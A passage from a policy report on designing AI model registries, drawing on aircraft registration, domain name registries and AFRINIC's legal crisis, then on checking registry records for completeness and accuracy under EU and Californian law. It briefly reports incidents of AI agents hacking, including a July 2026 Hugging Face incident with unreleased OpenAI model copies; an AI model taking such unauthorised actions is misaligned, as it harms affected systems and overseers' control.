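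| 15 June | ICAO warns all members of a significant safety concern |
| 22 June | The ICAO Council decides that Russia has broken the convention |

The treaty made clear which registration was valid. It also gave governments a way to share information. Several countries used their reporting duty under the treaty to tell ICAO which certificates they had suspended, and ICAO was able to circulate these details 16 days after Bermuda acted.

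But ICAO couldn't make Russia remove the entries. Its Assembly, in which all members vote, passed a resolution condemning the infractions and urging Russia to resolve them (ICAO, 2023). Some countries also kept letting the planes in. An Aeroflot Airbus flew from Sri Lanka to Moscow on 6 June, more than three months after Bermuda suspended the plane's certificate. Others flew to and from Egypt, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan.

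Refusing entry had more effect than a resolution, because Russia could ignore a resolution but couldn't fly to China without permission to land. AVweb reported that Russia asked Bermuda to deregister the planes, probably because China had banned aircraft registered in two countries at once.

The Russian case suggests that AI registries should plan for a member that openly breaks the rules. If a government seized a foreign developer's local branch and registered its model as a domestic product, the other members would need to know at once which entry counted. The original registry could mark its entry as disputed, and buyers elsewhere could refuse the second one. The AI case is harder because Russia could keep only the planes within its reach, while one stolen set of weights could be copied to any number of data centres.

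### Owners who want privacy

The American register used to be open to anyone. Aircraft broadcast their position in flight and websites collect these signals, so people could match them with the register to find out who owned a plane overhead. Some used the information to send owners anonymous threats and complaints, according to Flying's *FAA to Restrict Access to Aircraft Registration Database*.

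Congress responded in 2024 with a data privacy section in the FAA Reauthorization Act. Since 28 March 2025, private owners have been able to ask the FAA to withhold details such as their names and addresses from its websites (FAA, 2025). The law gave the agency until 16 May 2026 to establish a procedure for these requests (Federal Register, 2025). At the end of July 2026, industry groups were still writing to the FAA about how to apply the law, in a letter published by the pilots' association AOPA as *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026).

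When the change began, the law firm Husch Blackwell asked whether companies could use it as well as individuals. In 2018, individuals held 47 percent of US registrations, while corporations and limited liability companies held 41 percent, so including companies could hide much more of the register. The firm also asked whether buyers and lenders could still trace an aircraft's owner.

Aircraft owners who have received threats have good reason to keep their addresses off a public website. But the United States began hiding owners' names before it had a reliable way to verify them. Outsiders had helped expose the register's weaknesses, including the Boston Globe in a 2017 investigation that GAO cites. With fewer names public, the FAA will have to find more of the false entries itself.

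AI registries can largely avoid this conflict because frontier developers are companies. A registry can publish the company's name and keep its employees' phone numbers and home addresses private, much as New York plans to leave contact details off its public list.

### What would work for AI models

The rule of one nationality suits an aircraft because an aircraft can only be in one place at a time. M can run in several countries at once, and each will want its own file on it. Under a strict version of the rule, the United States and China would also keep most of the main records, since most frontier developers are based there, but the United States has no federal registry for them.

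A federation could adopt a narrower version by making one registry responsible for M's basic facts. That registry could hand over the role only by issuing a certificate like the one for aircraft. This would prevent duplicate entries while letting the EU keep its notifications.

M's developer could also provide a partial counterpart to an aircraft's visible mark by sending M's identifier with every answer, which a customer's software could look up. An inspector can compare an aircraft's painted mark with the serial number on the airframe, but only an inspector inside the developer's data centre could make the same comparison for M, using the registered hash of the weights.

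Airport checks would be the hardest part of the aircraft system to reproduce for AI models, and the rest of the system depends on them for enforcement. Every flight has to land, usually in front of officials, while a request to a foreign model looks like any other internet traffic. The nearest equivalents to airports are the companies that rent out large computing clusters. Governments could require these companies to refuse to run frontier models without a valid registration, just as China turned away aircraft registered in two countries.

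That would not reach a developer that owned its data centres, so governments would also need buyers to check models, for example through the duty on businesses that McKernon and colleagues propose. Governments could start with their own purchases. If public hospitals and government departments in New York, California and the EU bought only registered models, M's developer would lose a large group of customers by staying off the register.

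## What do domain name registries show about access and control?

The internet has a master list of name endings such as .com and .org, whereas aviation has no world register. One organisation manages the internet's list, and thousands of others keep the detailed records. Governments, companies and campaigners have argued for decades over who may read those records and who should control the list.

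### One short list and many registries

Computers reach one another through numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names that people can remember into those numbers. When someone types example.com into a browser, a computer called a resolver, which usually belongs to an internet provider, finds the number in three steps:

1. It gets the address of the .com servers from a root server.
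2. It gets the address of example.com's own servers from a .com server.
3. It gets the number from one of those servers.

The root is the list of all the endings, with about 1,400 entries in a file of a few megabytes. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which have copies at more than a thousand sites. Resolvers can check a digital signature to detect unauthorised changes to the list.

Below the root, each ending has a registry operator that keeps the database of its names. Verisign, an American company, runs .com, and the non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org. Most people buy a name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy, which adds the name to the operator's database. There were 411.6 million registered names worldwide at the end of September 2026, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*.

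Many firms share the daily work of running the domain name system, but every top-level domain, such as .com, depends on the root zone. If someone removed .com from the root zone, names under .com would stop working within about two days, as resolvers discarded the answers they had stored.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, manages the root of the domain name system and sets rules through its contracts with registry operators and registrars. Registrars pass many of the terms on to their customers. ICANN isn't a government, so its strongest sanction is to end a firm's contract. The operators of national endings such as .uk have no contractual obligations to ICANN, according to its *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025).

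The directory described earlier for a federation of AI registries would, like the root, contain little more than identifiers and pointers to fuller records.

### The open directory closes

From the early 1980s, anyone could look up who owned a domain name in a directory called WHOIS. ICANN's contracts later required registrars to collect and publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Owners who wanted privacy could pay a service to list its own details instead.

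The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, with heavy fines for breaking it. Registrars could not easily justify publishing private individuals' home addresses. The law had been passed two years earlier, but ICANN waited until eight days before the deadline to adopt a temporary rule that let registrars hide owners' details.

EPAG, a German registrar, went further and stopped collecting details of separate administrative and technical contacts. ICANN sued it on the day the law took effect, and within a week a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to collect them. ICANN's worldwide contract could not make a company gather personal data that a court in its own country considered unnecessary. A federation of AI registries could face the same problem if its common fields included personal details of a developer's staff.

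The European law protects people, but registrars hid the details of many companies too, because they often couldn't tell the two apart. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that outsiders couldn't identify the owners of 86.5 percent of the names it studied, up from 24 percent before the change. It thought only about 11.5 percent belonged to individuals the law protected.

### What investigators lost and owners gained

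Security researchers had used WHOIS to link domain names to each other. If a fraudster registered 200 names with the same phone number, a researcher who found one fake banking site could find the other 199 names, perhaps before the fraudster had used them. This worked even when the phone number was false, as long as the fraudster reused it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2018 that the loss of public records would significantly hamper investigators around the world. In 2021, two industry groups, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, surveyed 277 users of the directory. Two-thirds said they had become less able to detect malicious names. The survey is good evidence that investigators' work became harder, but it recorded the opinions of people who had lost access and did not measure whether crime increased.

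Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to the open directory for years. A dissident with a website had to publish a home address, pay for a privacy service or give false details. Spammers collected contact details from the directory, and stalkers used it to find their victims. After 2018, domain owners got privacy protection for free, and many registrars extended it to customers outside Europe.

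### A directory that can tell readers apart

WHOIS gave every user the same plain text. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), sends records in a standard format over an encrypted connection and lets the server check who is asking. One server could then show the public when a name expires and show police who owns it. In January 2025, ICANN stopped requiring the firms it contracts with to run WHOIS for most domain endings.

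RDAP makes tiered access possible, but someone still has to decide who belongs in each tier. In 2020, groups within ICANN agreed on a plan for a central system that would accredit requesters and pass their requests to registrars. ICANN estimated that it would cost $20 million to $27 million to build and $14 million to $107 million a year to run. The range for running costs was wide because nobody knew how many people would use the system. Identity checks were a main reason for the expense.

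ICANN first piloted a simpler system without the identity checks, the Registration Data Request Service, from November 2023 to November 2025. A requester filled in a standard form, and the service passed it to the registrar that had sold the domain name. Registrars could choose whether to take part, and each decided whether to release the data.

ICANN (2026) reported that 56 registrars joined at the start. Participation peaked at 95 in February 2025, when they managed 60 percent of eligible names, and ended at 80, with 46 percent. Requesters opened more than 13,700 accounts but submitted only about 3,700 requests, or about five a day. The registrars' decisions were:

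| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Approved | 26% |
| Denied | 55% |
| Partly approved, or the data was already public | 19% |

If requests had been spread evenly across all eligible names, someone seeking the owner of a random name at the end of the pilot would have had roughly a 12 percent chance of full approval (46 percent of 26 percent). That explains why many people who opened accounts might not have bothered to file a request.

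Requesters complained about how registrars refused requests, as well as how often. At a meeting reported in CircleID's *Meeting Report ICANN's Registration Data Request Service Requestor Experiences* (2024), they said that a response of just "denied" did not explain what was wrong with a request. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *Successes and Challenges* suspected some registrars of sending automatic rejections to discourage people from using the service.

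Domain Incite reported that Tucows, one of the largest registrars, left the pilot, arguing that the service harmed privacy and made refusals look more common than they were. Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* shows that requests to the company fell from just over 2,000 in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025. Investigators may have found other ways to trace domain owners or stopped expecting answers.

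The service also worked badly in emergencies. A requester could mark a request as expedited, but registrars had no duty to answer it faster. Registrars considered the service unsuitable for urgent requests because it couldn't confirm that a requester was a police officer and didn't alert them when a request arrived. It also couldn't tell domain owners that a registrar had disclosed their details. ICANN's review committee recommended keeping the service, improving it and adding identity checks, starting with police.

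Since August 2025, a binding ICANN policy has set out how registrars must process requests for hidden data. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints in the policy's first seven months or so, of which 26 led to investigations of registrars. ICANN closed 47 others as out of scope, in some cases because the complainant had no evidence of having asked the registrar first.

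### The end of US stewardship

Until 2016, the US government had a formal role in every change to the DNS root zone file. ICANN checked each request, the Department of Commerce confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and Verisign edited the file. Other governments objected to one country having this role, even though the department's part was largely clerical.

The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up the role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Internet companies, engineers, governments and user groups spent two years agreeing on the arrangements. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

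ICANN then took over the department's role, and Verisign continued to edit the file under a contract with ICANN. To replace the government's check on ICANN, five groups representing its users, suppliers and advisers gained the power to reject its budgets and remove its directors. Governments together make up one of the five groups.

Ukraine tested the new arrangement within days of Russia's invasion in 2022, when it asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the root. ICANN refused, saying that it had to stay neutral and had no power to disconnect a country on its own. The refusal protected ordinary Russian users as well as their government. It also showed the value of maintaining the list without judging who deserves to be on it. A directory of AI registries could adopt the same rule, so that a dispute over one registry's conduct would not make its records impossible to find.

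### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards and access, controlled the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. In November 2019 it announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Less than five months earlier, ICANN had removed the 10 percent annual cap on .org price increases.

Charities and other owners of .org names feared that the buyer, Ethos, would raise prices or close sites under pressure from governments and companies. Ethos replied that the registry's income would give the Internet Society a permanent endowment, and it offered to cap price rises at an average of 10 percent a year for a limited period.

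ICANN could stop the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. It hesitated for months. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the deal, and the board did so two weeks later. The board objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that had to satisfy investors and repay $360 million of debt.

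Without the consent clause, the owners of more than ten million domain names would have had no effective way to stop the sale. A government that hires a contractor to run an AI registry should likewise have the right to block a sale of the contractor or its parent company. This right would matter most if an AI developer or one of its investors wanted to buy the contractor.

### The price of .com

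Verisign can normally renew its contract to run .com without an auction. Customers who dislike the price can choose another domain ending, but they can't move an existing .com name to a cheaper operator. Limits on the price therefore come from Verisign's separate agreements with ICANN and the US government.

The government froze the wholesale price at $7.85 a year in 2012. A 2018 amendment ended the freeze. The Trump administration said this allowed "market-based pricing flexibility", according to CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign* (2018). Verisign can now raise the price by up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of a six-year term.

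The latest rise took the .com price from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026. This was the maximum allowed, according to Murphy's *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* (2026). Once all of the more than 160 million .com names have renewed, the extra 71 cents will be worth over $110 million a year. If Verisign uses every permitted increase, the price will reach about $13.45 by 2029, according to webhosting.today's *Verisign starts a four-year .com price cycle* (2026). That is 71 percent more than the frozen price.

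The American government renewed its .com agreement with Verisign in November 2024 despite recognising concerns about the price. NTIA's *com Cooperative Agreement* explains that the telecommunications agency has no authority to set .com prices, and that Verisign could charge more if the agreement ended. The government gave up its role in the root in 2016, but through this agreement it still limits what the largest registry can charge.

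Fees would matter much less in an AI registry, since a developer could easily pay thousands of times more than a .com owner. But a contractor whose contract renewed almost automatically would still have little reason to correct bad records or answer officials quickly. A fixed term, like the one given to the company that runs the registry of aircraft claims, would avoid this.

### AFRINIC and the registrant that sued

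Numerical internet addresses have their own registries, one for each of five regions. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) serves Africa and part of the Indian Ocean. It is a private company in Mauritius, and the organisations that hold its addresses elect its board.

Older internet addresses are scarce, and people buy and lease them. Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 of them to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles. At an illustrative price of $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million. AFRINIC and the company later disagreed about whether a holder could use African addresses in other regions, and in 2021 AFRINIC moved to reclaim the company's addresses.

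Cloud Innovation won a court order that stopped AFRINIC from taking the addresses back, and another that froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for almost three months. Other disputes blocked board elections until the board had too few members to make decisions. A court then barred the remaining directors from acting, even to appoint a chief executive, according to ISPA (2025), the South African internet providers' association.

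| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A court appoints a receiver to run AFRINIC and hold elections |
| June 2025 | The receiver holds an election, then annuls it |
| July 2025 | Cloud Innovation asks the court to wind up AFRINIC |
| September 2025 | Members elect a new board |
| May 2026 | The court lets ICANN join the winding-up case |
| October 2026 | Cloud Innovation appears as a member on the Mauritian company register, and the receiver demands its removal |
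| January 2027 | A new chief executive is due to start |

AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists more than 90 proceedings between June 2020 and June 2026. Cloud Innovation brought more than half of them, including a claim for $1.8 billion. AFRINIC won or outlasted many of these cases, but each took time and money. AFRINIC told members its legal costs ran to millions of dollars.

AFRINIC is a party to the dispute, so its description of the lawsuits as a campaign to paralyse it is not neutral. Cloud Innovation argues that courts have repeatedly protected its rights and that liquidating AFRINIC under supervision would be safest for the networks that depend on it. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not-so-smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the whole conflict to the disagreement over using addresses outside Africa and warns that many proposed reforms would revive it.

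AFRINIC is in better condition than in 2024 but is not yet secure. It has a board, and Mike Silber, whose appointment needed the receiver's consent, will be its next chief executive (AFRINIC (2026)). It is still in receivership more than three years after a court appointed the first receiver. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* cites an unnamed judge as saying that the winding-up petition is due back in court in February 2027, but no published order confirms the date.

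The latest dispute concerns AFRINIC's own list of members. Cloud Innovation relies on a June 2025 court order to add it to that list, while AFRINIC cites a later oral ruling that called the company simply a "resource member" (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). An entry on the company register can carry the right to vote and appoint directors, so the outcome could affect who controls AFRINIC.

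The receivership kept the address records in use. The receiver approved new allocations throughout the board's absence, although Cloud Innovation disputes his authority to do so. ICANN had little influence over him. After the annulled election, ICANN's chief executive complained publicly that the receiver had given "sparse" answers to its questions (Lindqvist, 2025).

### Spare copies and emergency operators

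When the American registrar RegisterFly collapsed in 2007, many of its customers could not renew or move their domain names. Partly because of that collapse, ICANN is now better prepared for the failure of a domain name company. It requires registrars to deposit copies of their customers' records with an independent agent, an arrangement called data escrow. Registry operators also make deposits, usually every day.

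The copies are encrypted, and the agent checks that each one is complete and in the right format. The agent keeps the copies but can't use them. If the company fails or loses its contract, the agent gives them to ICANN, which can pass them to a successor.

ICANN also has contracts with emergency operators that can take over a domain ending at short notice. For newer endings, the trigger is a measured failure, such as four hours without working name lookups in a week, or 24 hours without access to ownership records. Many new operators also had to set aside money for several years of basic service. ICANN first used an emergency operator in December 2017, for the little-used ending .wed. Nobody has yet had to replace the operator of an ending as large as .com, so the arrangement is untested at that scale.

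National endings and regional address registries are outside this scheme. The rules for regional registries, written in 2001, cover how to set one up. After the events at AFRINIC, the five registries began to write rules for rescuing or replacing one. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*, which their joint organisation published in September 2026, includes:

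- an audit of each registry every five years
- a temporary emergency operator, for up to 90 days
- withdrawal of recognition with the support of two-thirds of the other registries, which means three of the four
- a ban on amending the rules while an emergency or a withdrawal is in progress

The 90-day limit stops an emergency operator from becoming permanent, but AFRINIC had no functioning board for far longer. An earlier draft would have let a quarter of a registry's members, or 2,000 if that was fewer, start the process of withdrawing recognition. Some commenters wanted safeguards so that members from one country or affiliated group couldn't do this alone, according to NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026).

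### A registry with a few dozen developers

An AI registry could easily adopt data escrow from domain name registries. With a few thousand entries, it could send its full contents to another government every night. The deposit could stay encrypted, with a third body, such as a court, holding the key. If the registry also published cryptographic commitments to its records on a ledger, a successor could check that nobody had altered the copy.

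An AI registry would need more preparation for emergency operation than a domain name registry, because it would hold government secrets as well as names. If New York's system failed, a contract alone might not entitle California's staff to open the confidential file on model M. New York would need a law naming the replacement operator, the events that trigger the change and the date the replacement's power ends.

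The difficulties with requests for hidden data mostly come from the number of possible requesters. ICANN's planned system had to allow for an unknown number of them from every country, and the pilot had 13,700 accounts. Probably only dozens of offices might want confidential records about frontier models, so a registry could confirm each one's identity by telephone, give it a named contact and avoid most of the cost.

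Domain registrars decide whether to reveal their own customers' details, and disclosure brings them legal risk and no income. An AI registry should instead give that decision to an official who must meet a deadline and explain any refusal. If London police asked for M's test results after an attack, the developer could object to their release but could not ignore the request.

Some of what security researchers lost has no close equivalent in a registry of frontier AI models, because nobody needs a shared phone number to find connections among 30 well-known companies. Ownership is the exception. One investor might hold stakes in several developers through different trustees, and readers could discover this only by comparing the owners listed in each filing.

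A registry with few registrants also depends more on each one paying, which is rarely a problem for domain registries. ICANN spreads its costs over hundreds of millions of names, at well under a dollar a year for each. New York will divide the whole cost of its office among perhaps a few dozen firms, so one that refuses to pay will leave a noticeable gap. The state should be able to cover the shortfall from other money while it recovers the debt.

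Lawsuits are the more serious risk. AFRINIC could barely afford to fight one determined company, and New York will register only firms with large revenues, which could probably afford long cases. A government office is safer than AFRINIC in one respect, because registrants can't vote for its directors or ask a court to dissolve it. But a developer could still ask a judge to suspend the registry's rules during a case that might take years. Until the case ends, the law should keep existing entries and filing duties in force for everyone else, and let the registry mark only the disputed entry as under appeal.

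## Can a registry tell whether its records are true and complete?

Spare copies and emergency operators keep a registry's records safe, but the records may have been wrong or incomplete to begin with. With model M as the example, a registry can fail in three ways:

- The record is missing, because the developer never registered M.
- The record is false. The developer might understate M's training compute, for example.
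- The record is stale. It was correct in June 2027, but the developer fine-tuned M in October and did not update it.

All three designs have these problems because the developer supplies the facts in each. The designs differ in who is likely to notice the problems.

| Problem | Single registry | Federation | Public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Inspectors can look for unregistered models | One member may list a model that another lacks | Anyone can see that a model on sale has no entry |
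| False record | Officials can demand the developer's own logs | Two members may hold different figures | Outsiders can compare public entries with what they know |
| Stale record | Staff can chase or fine the developer | Another member may have a newer entry | Anyone can see the date of the last entry |

Cross-checking in a federation can miss false records. A developer that lied to New York about M's compute would probably give California and the EU the same figure, so three matching records would be weak evidence that it is true. If the members copied one another's records, the match would be no evidence at all. The check works better when members get their information at different times or from different people. For example, the European Commission will have an estimate from before M's training, while an Illinois auditor could see the company's documents a year later.

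A public ledger helps mostly with missing and stale records. If the ledger holds only a cryptographic commitment to a figure, outsiders can prove that nobody has changed the figure but can't check whether it is true. An office that can demand evidence can catch false records most easily. A single registry has that power only if the law grants it, and members of a federation can have it too.

### How many records are missing?

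The best evidence on missing records comes from a separate EU requirement. Since August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training data, based on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. Each developer publishes its own summaries, and there is no official list of them. Maynard collected some of the summaries and found several by working backwards from an academic survey and from the pages where developers describe their models.

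Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models, only short descriptions in other documents. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) identified four summaries, none from a leading developer. It also found a Microsoft document that resembled a summary.

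The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 public summaries and judged that about 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December, the Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, stood at 80 found and 46 missing.

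The threat of fines is the most likely reason for the jump from four summaries to 39, although developers also released more models in those months. But about a third of summaries were still missing in both August and December. These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models.

Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries with web searches and AI search tools, and by hand through model pages, company legal pages and technical reports. This method can miss summaries that exist. The AI Accountability Lab found some by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page instead of with its model documentation. A registry with a single place to file would largely solve this problem.

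Deciding which models need a summary is also hard. By August, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether the law treated them as one model or two. Google had covered whole families of significantly different models with one document.

The list of missing summaries is probably incomplete as well. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and noted that Moonshot, Alibaba and others had recently released models. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries by December, but neither of the lab's lists included a model from Moonshot or Alibaba. The lab may have been unsure whether those models were on the EU market.

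### Checking the official list against independent ones

Officials can look for missing models by comparing their registry with someone else's list. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than two thousand models, including large models that their developers have not registered anywhere. It looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by reviewing recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such training, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also looked for models from less well-known developers that scored at least as well on standard tests as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold.

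This search can also pick out the wrong models, because training keeps getting more efficient and a good score no longer shows that a model is above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists "unconfirmed" models separately, and a registry could do the same with models that officials suspect belong on it.

Two lists compiled separately can also suggest how many models are on neither. Suppose the Commission's list has 30 models, Epoch AI's has 33, and 25 are on both. Epoch AI has then found 25 of the 30 official models, or five-sixths. If it found the same share of all models, its 33 would be five-sixths of the total:

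**estimated total = 30 × 33 ÷ 25 ≈ 40**

The two lists together name 38 different models, so about two would be on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It would probably underestimate the number of AI models, because famous models are likely to be on both lists and secret ones on neither.

Outsiders could make better lists if developers published more. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) calls on companies to publish each model's training compute. Companies already know this figure and the Commission requires it in notifications, so publishing it would take almost no extra work.

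### Models that stay inside the company

Registering a model only when it is released can be too late. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, most of the AI agents involved were copies of an OpenAI model that the public could not use. Narayan notes that developers often run their more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than in their public products.

EU law covers some of these models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. M would probably meet this test if its developer used it to decide which European customers' accounts to close. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes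 models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the most capable unreleased models may have no registry entry.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers last summer's incidents. In California, developers must publish a report on each model before deploying it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, although a large developer's general safety framework must cover internal use. State officials receive summaries of the risks from internal models, but they have no list of those models.

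A registry could instead require an entry once a company's staff start using a model for real work. For M, this would be May 2027, up to two months before its sale. Officials would still need a way to find developers that ignored the rule. Nobody outside the company would see the model, so the evidence would have to come from an employee or from signs of the computing it needs, such as chip purchases and electricity use.

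### When does a changed model need a new entry?

Officials can't tell whether a record is missing until they know what counts as a separate model. The EU guidelines define this differently for the original developer and for everyone else.

For the original developer, a model begins with its main training run, the large run that builds its general abilities. If the developer later modifies the model, it still counts as the same model, however much computing the changes use. If GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol came from the same run, OpenAI would need only one summary for both. The AI Accountability Lab nevertheless plans to treat models that share a run as separate.

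A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know how much compute the original training used and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the legal compute threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

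Suppose M's developer licenses M's weights to a company that makes banking software, and the company fine-tunes M with 10^25 operations. If the company knows M's compute, the limit for becoming responsible is a third of that figure, or 10^26 operations, and the company has used only a tenth of the limit. If M's compute is secret and the company can't estimate it, the company has used three times the substitute limit and must notify the Commission of a new model. The change would then need a registry entry only because M's compute is secret. The Commission could avoid this by telling licensees the figure in confidence.

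Other ways of making a model from existing ones produce equally odd results:

| What happens | Computing that counts | New notification in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| M's developer doubles M's training compute by continuing to train it | 6 × 10^26 in total | No, it is still M |
| A firm distils M, which means training a smaller model on M's answers | 5 × 10^24, including the work of producing the answers | No, because M's own training does not count |
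| A developer merges the weights of two of its models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25, although merging takes almost no computing | Yes, because the total is above 10^25 |

The distilled model deserves the most attention because it might do much of what M can do and still stay off the list. The Commission could designate it, but would first have to learn that it exists. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the one-third rule, so most fine-tuned versions will not be registered separately, including any trained to answer dangerous requests.

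Whether a model needs a new entry should therefore depend on changes in its safeguards and capabilities as well as compute, whoever makes them. Each entry should also name any earlier models that the model was built from. In its training summary for Bielik, the Polish open-source project SpeakLeash identifies the model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. But Blankvoort and colleagues found that the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 gives no details of the earlier model behind it.

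### Finding stale records

Under the EU's rule for the original developer, the Commission may never receive an updated compute figure for M. The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. M's figure after fine-tuning, 3.3 × 10^26, is 10 percent above the estimate made before training, so the old notification would still be within the margin. The developer must update its technical documentation, but officials see that only on request.

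Readers need to know how old a record is. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* includes checks on whether a training summary has a version number and a date, links to earlier versions, and indicates whether a newer one has replaced it. A registry could require all of these. It should also show when the developer last confirmed each entry, because an entry may be unchanged because it is still correct or because the developer forgot to update it.

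Software could do some of the checking. Developers that sell access to their models publish the models' names. The registry could compare these lists with its entries every day and alert staff to any new name. This check could detect the October version of M within a day, even if the developer filed nothing. It would miss changes that a developer makes without renaming the model.

### Checking whether a figure is true

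Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, left open what a model registry should store and how anyone could verify it. The two questions belong together, since a false entry that nobody can test is likely to stay in the registry. Training compute is one of the better facts to collect because officials can calculate it in two ways, both of which the European Commission describes:

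**compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average share of peak speed used**

**compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Suppose M's 40,000 chips each have a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and run at half that speed for 90 days. The first formula gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If M has a trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the second gives 3 × 10^26. Officials would have little reason to doubt the reported figure.

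A large gap between the two results could mean that the developer hid some of the training data or used the chips for a second, unregistered model. The gap may also have an innocent cause, because the second formula suits only some model designs and leaves out the computation used to generate artificial training data. The first formula is harder to cheat, since chip suppliers and electricity companies have their own records.

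Outsiders who lack these details can detect only large errors. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are rough, so they would probably expose a developer that reported a tenth of M's compute, but not one that left out a fifth. Small errors matter near a threshold. A developer could, by honest mistake, report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25, and the reported figure would fall below the EU's threshold.

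Descriptions of training data are much harder to verify. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. None had listed the websites from which they collected data themselves. Nobody can disprove an entry that vague. In the document that resembled a summary, Microsoft answered the question of whether public data had gone into training by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". An online form that accepted only yes or no would have prevented that answer.

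The lab's grades do not measure whether summaries are true, because its method assumes that an entry is correct unless the document contradicts itself. A clear, complete but false summary could earn an A, so officials shouldn't treat a good grade as verification.

### Information requests

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from developers, including the evidence behind a filing, and run its own evaluations of their models. It can also require safety measures and order a model off the market.

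The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

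The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about hacking by their AI agents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A registry that could only store filings would have had to accept those documents.

By requesting information, officials can confirm that a company has a document and that its answers are consistent. But the company still writes the answers, so officials should ask for material that is hard to invent afterwards, such as computer logs from the training run. They also have to know what to ask about. The AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic because it already knew about the incidents, but it could ask about M's October version only if someone knew that version existed.

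### Auditors

An independent auditor can compare a company's filing with its internal records and repeat some of its tests. California's frontier AI law does not require such audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that officials may therefore be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites an expert report for California, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding.

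In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on how independent organisations can assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The state does not yet have an official list of frontier developers.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on how to carry out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to improve its ability to evaluate AI. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. That will not work if too few people in government can judge the evidence. The report's list of contributors suggests that few people have these skills. One contributor has since joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser now works at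 OpenAI.

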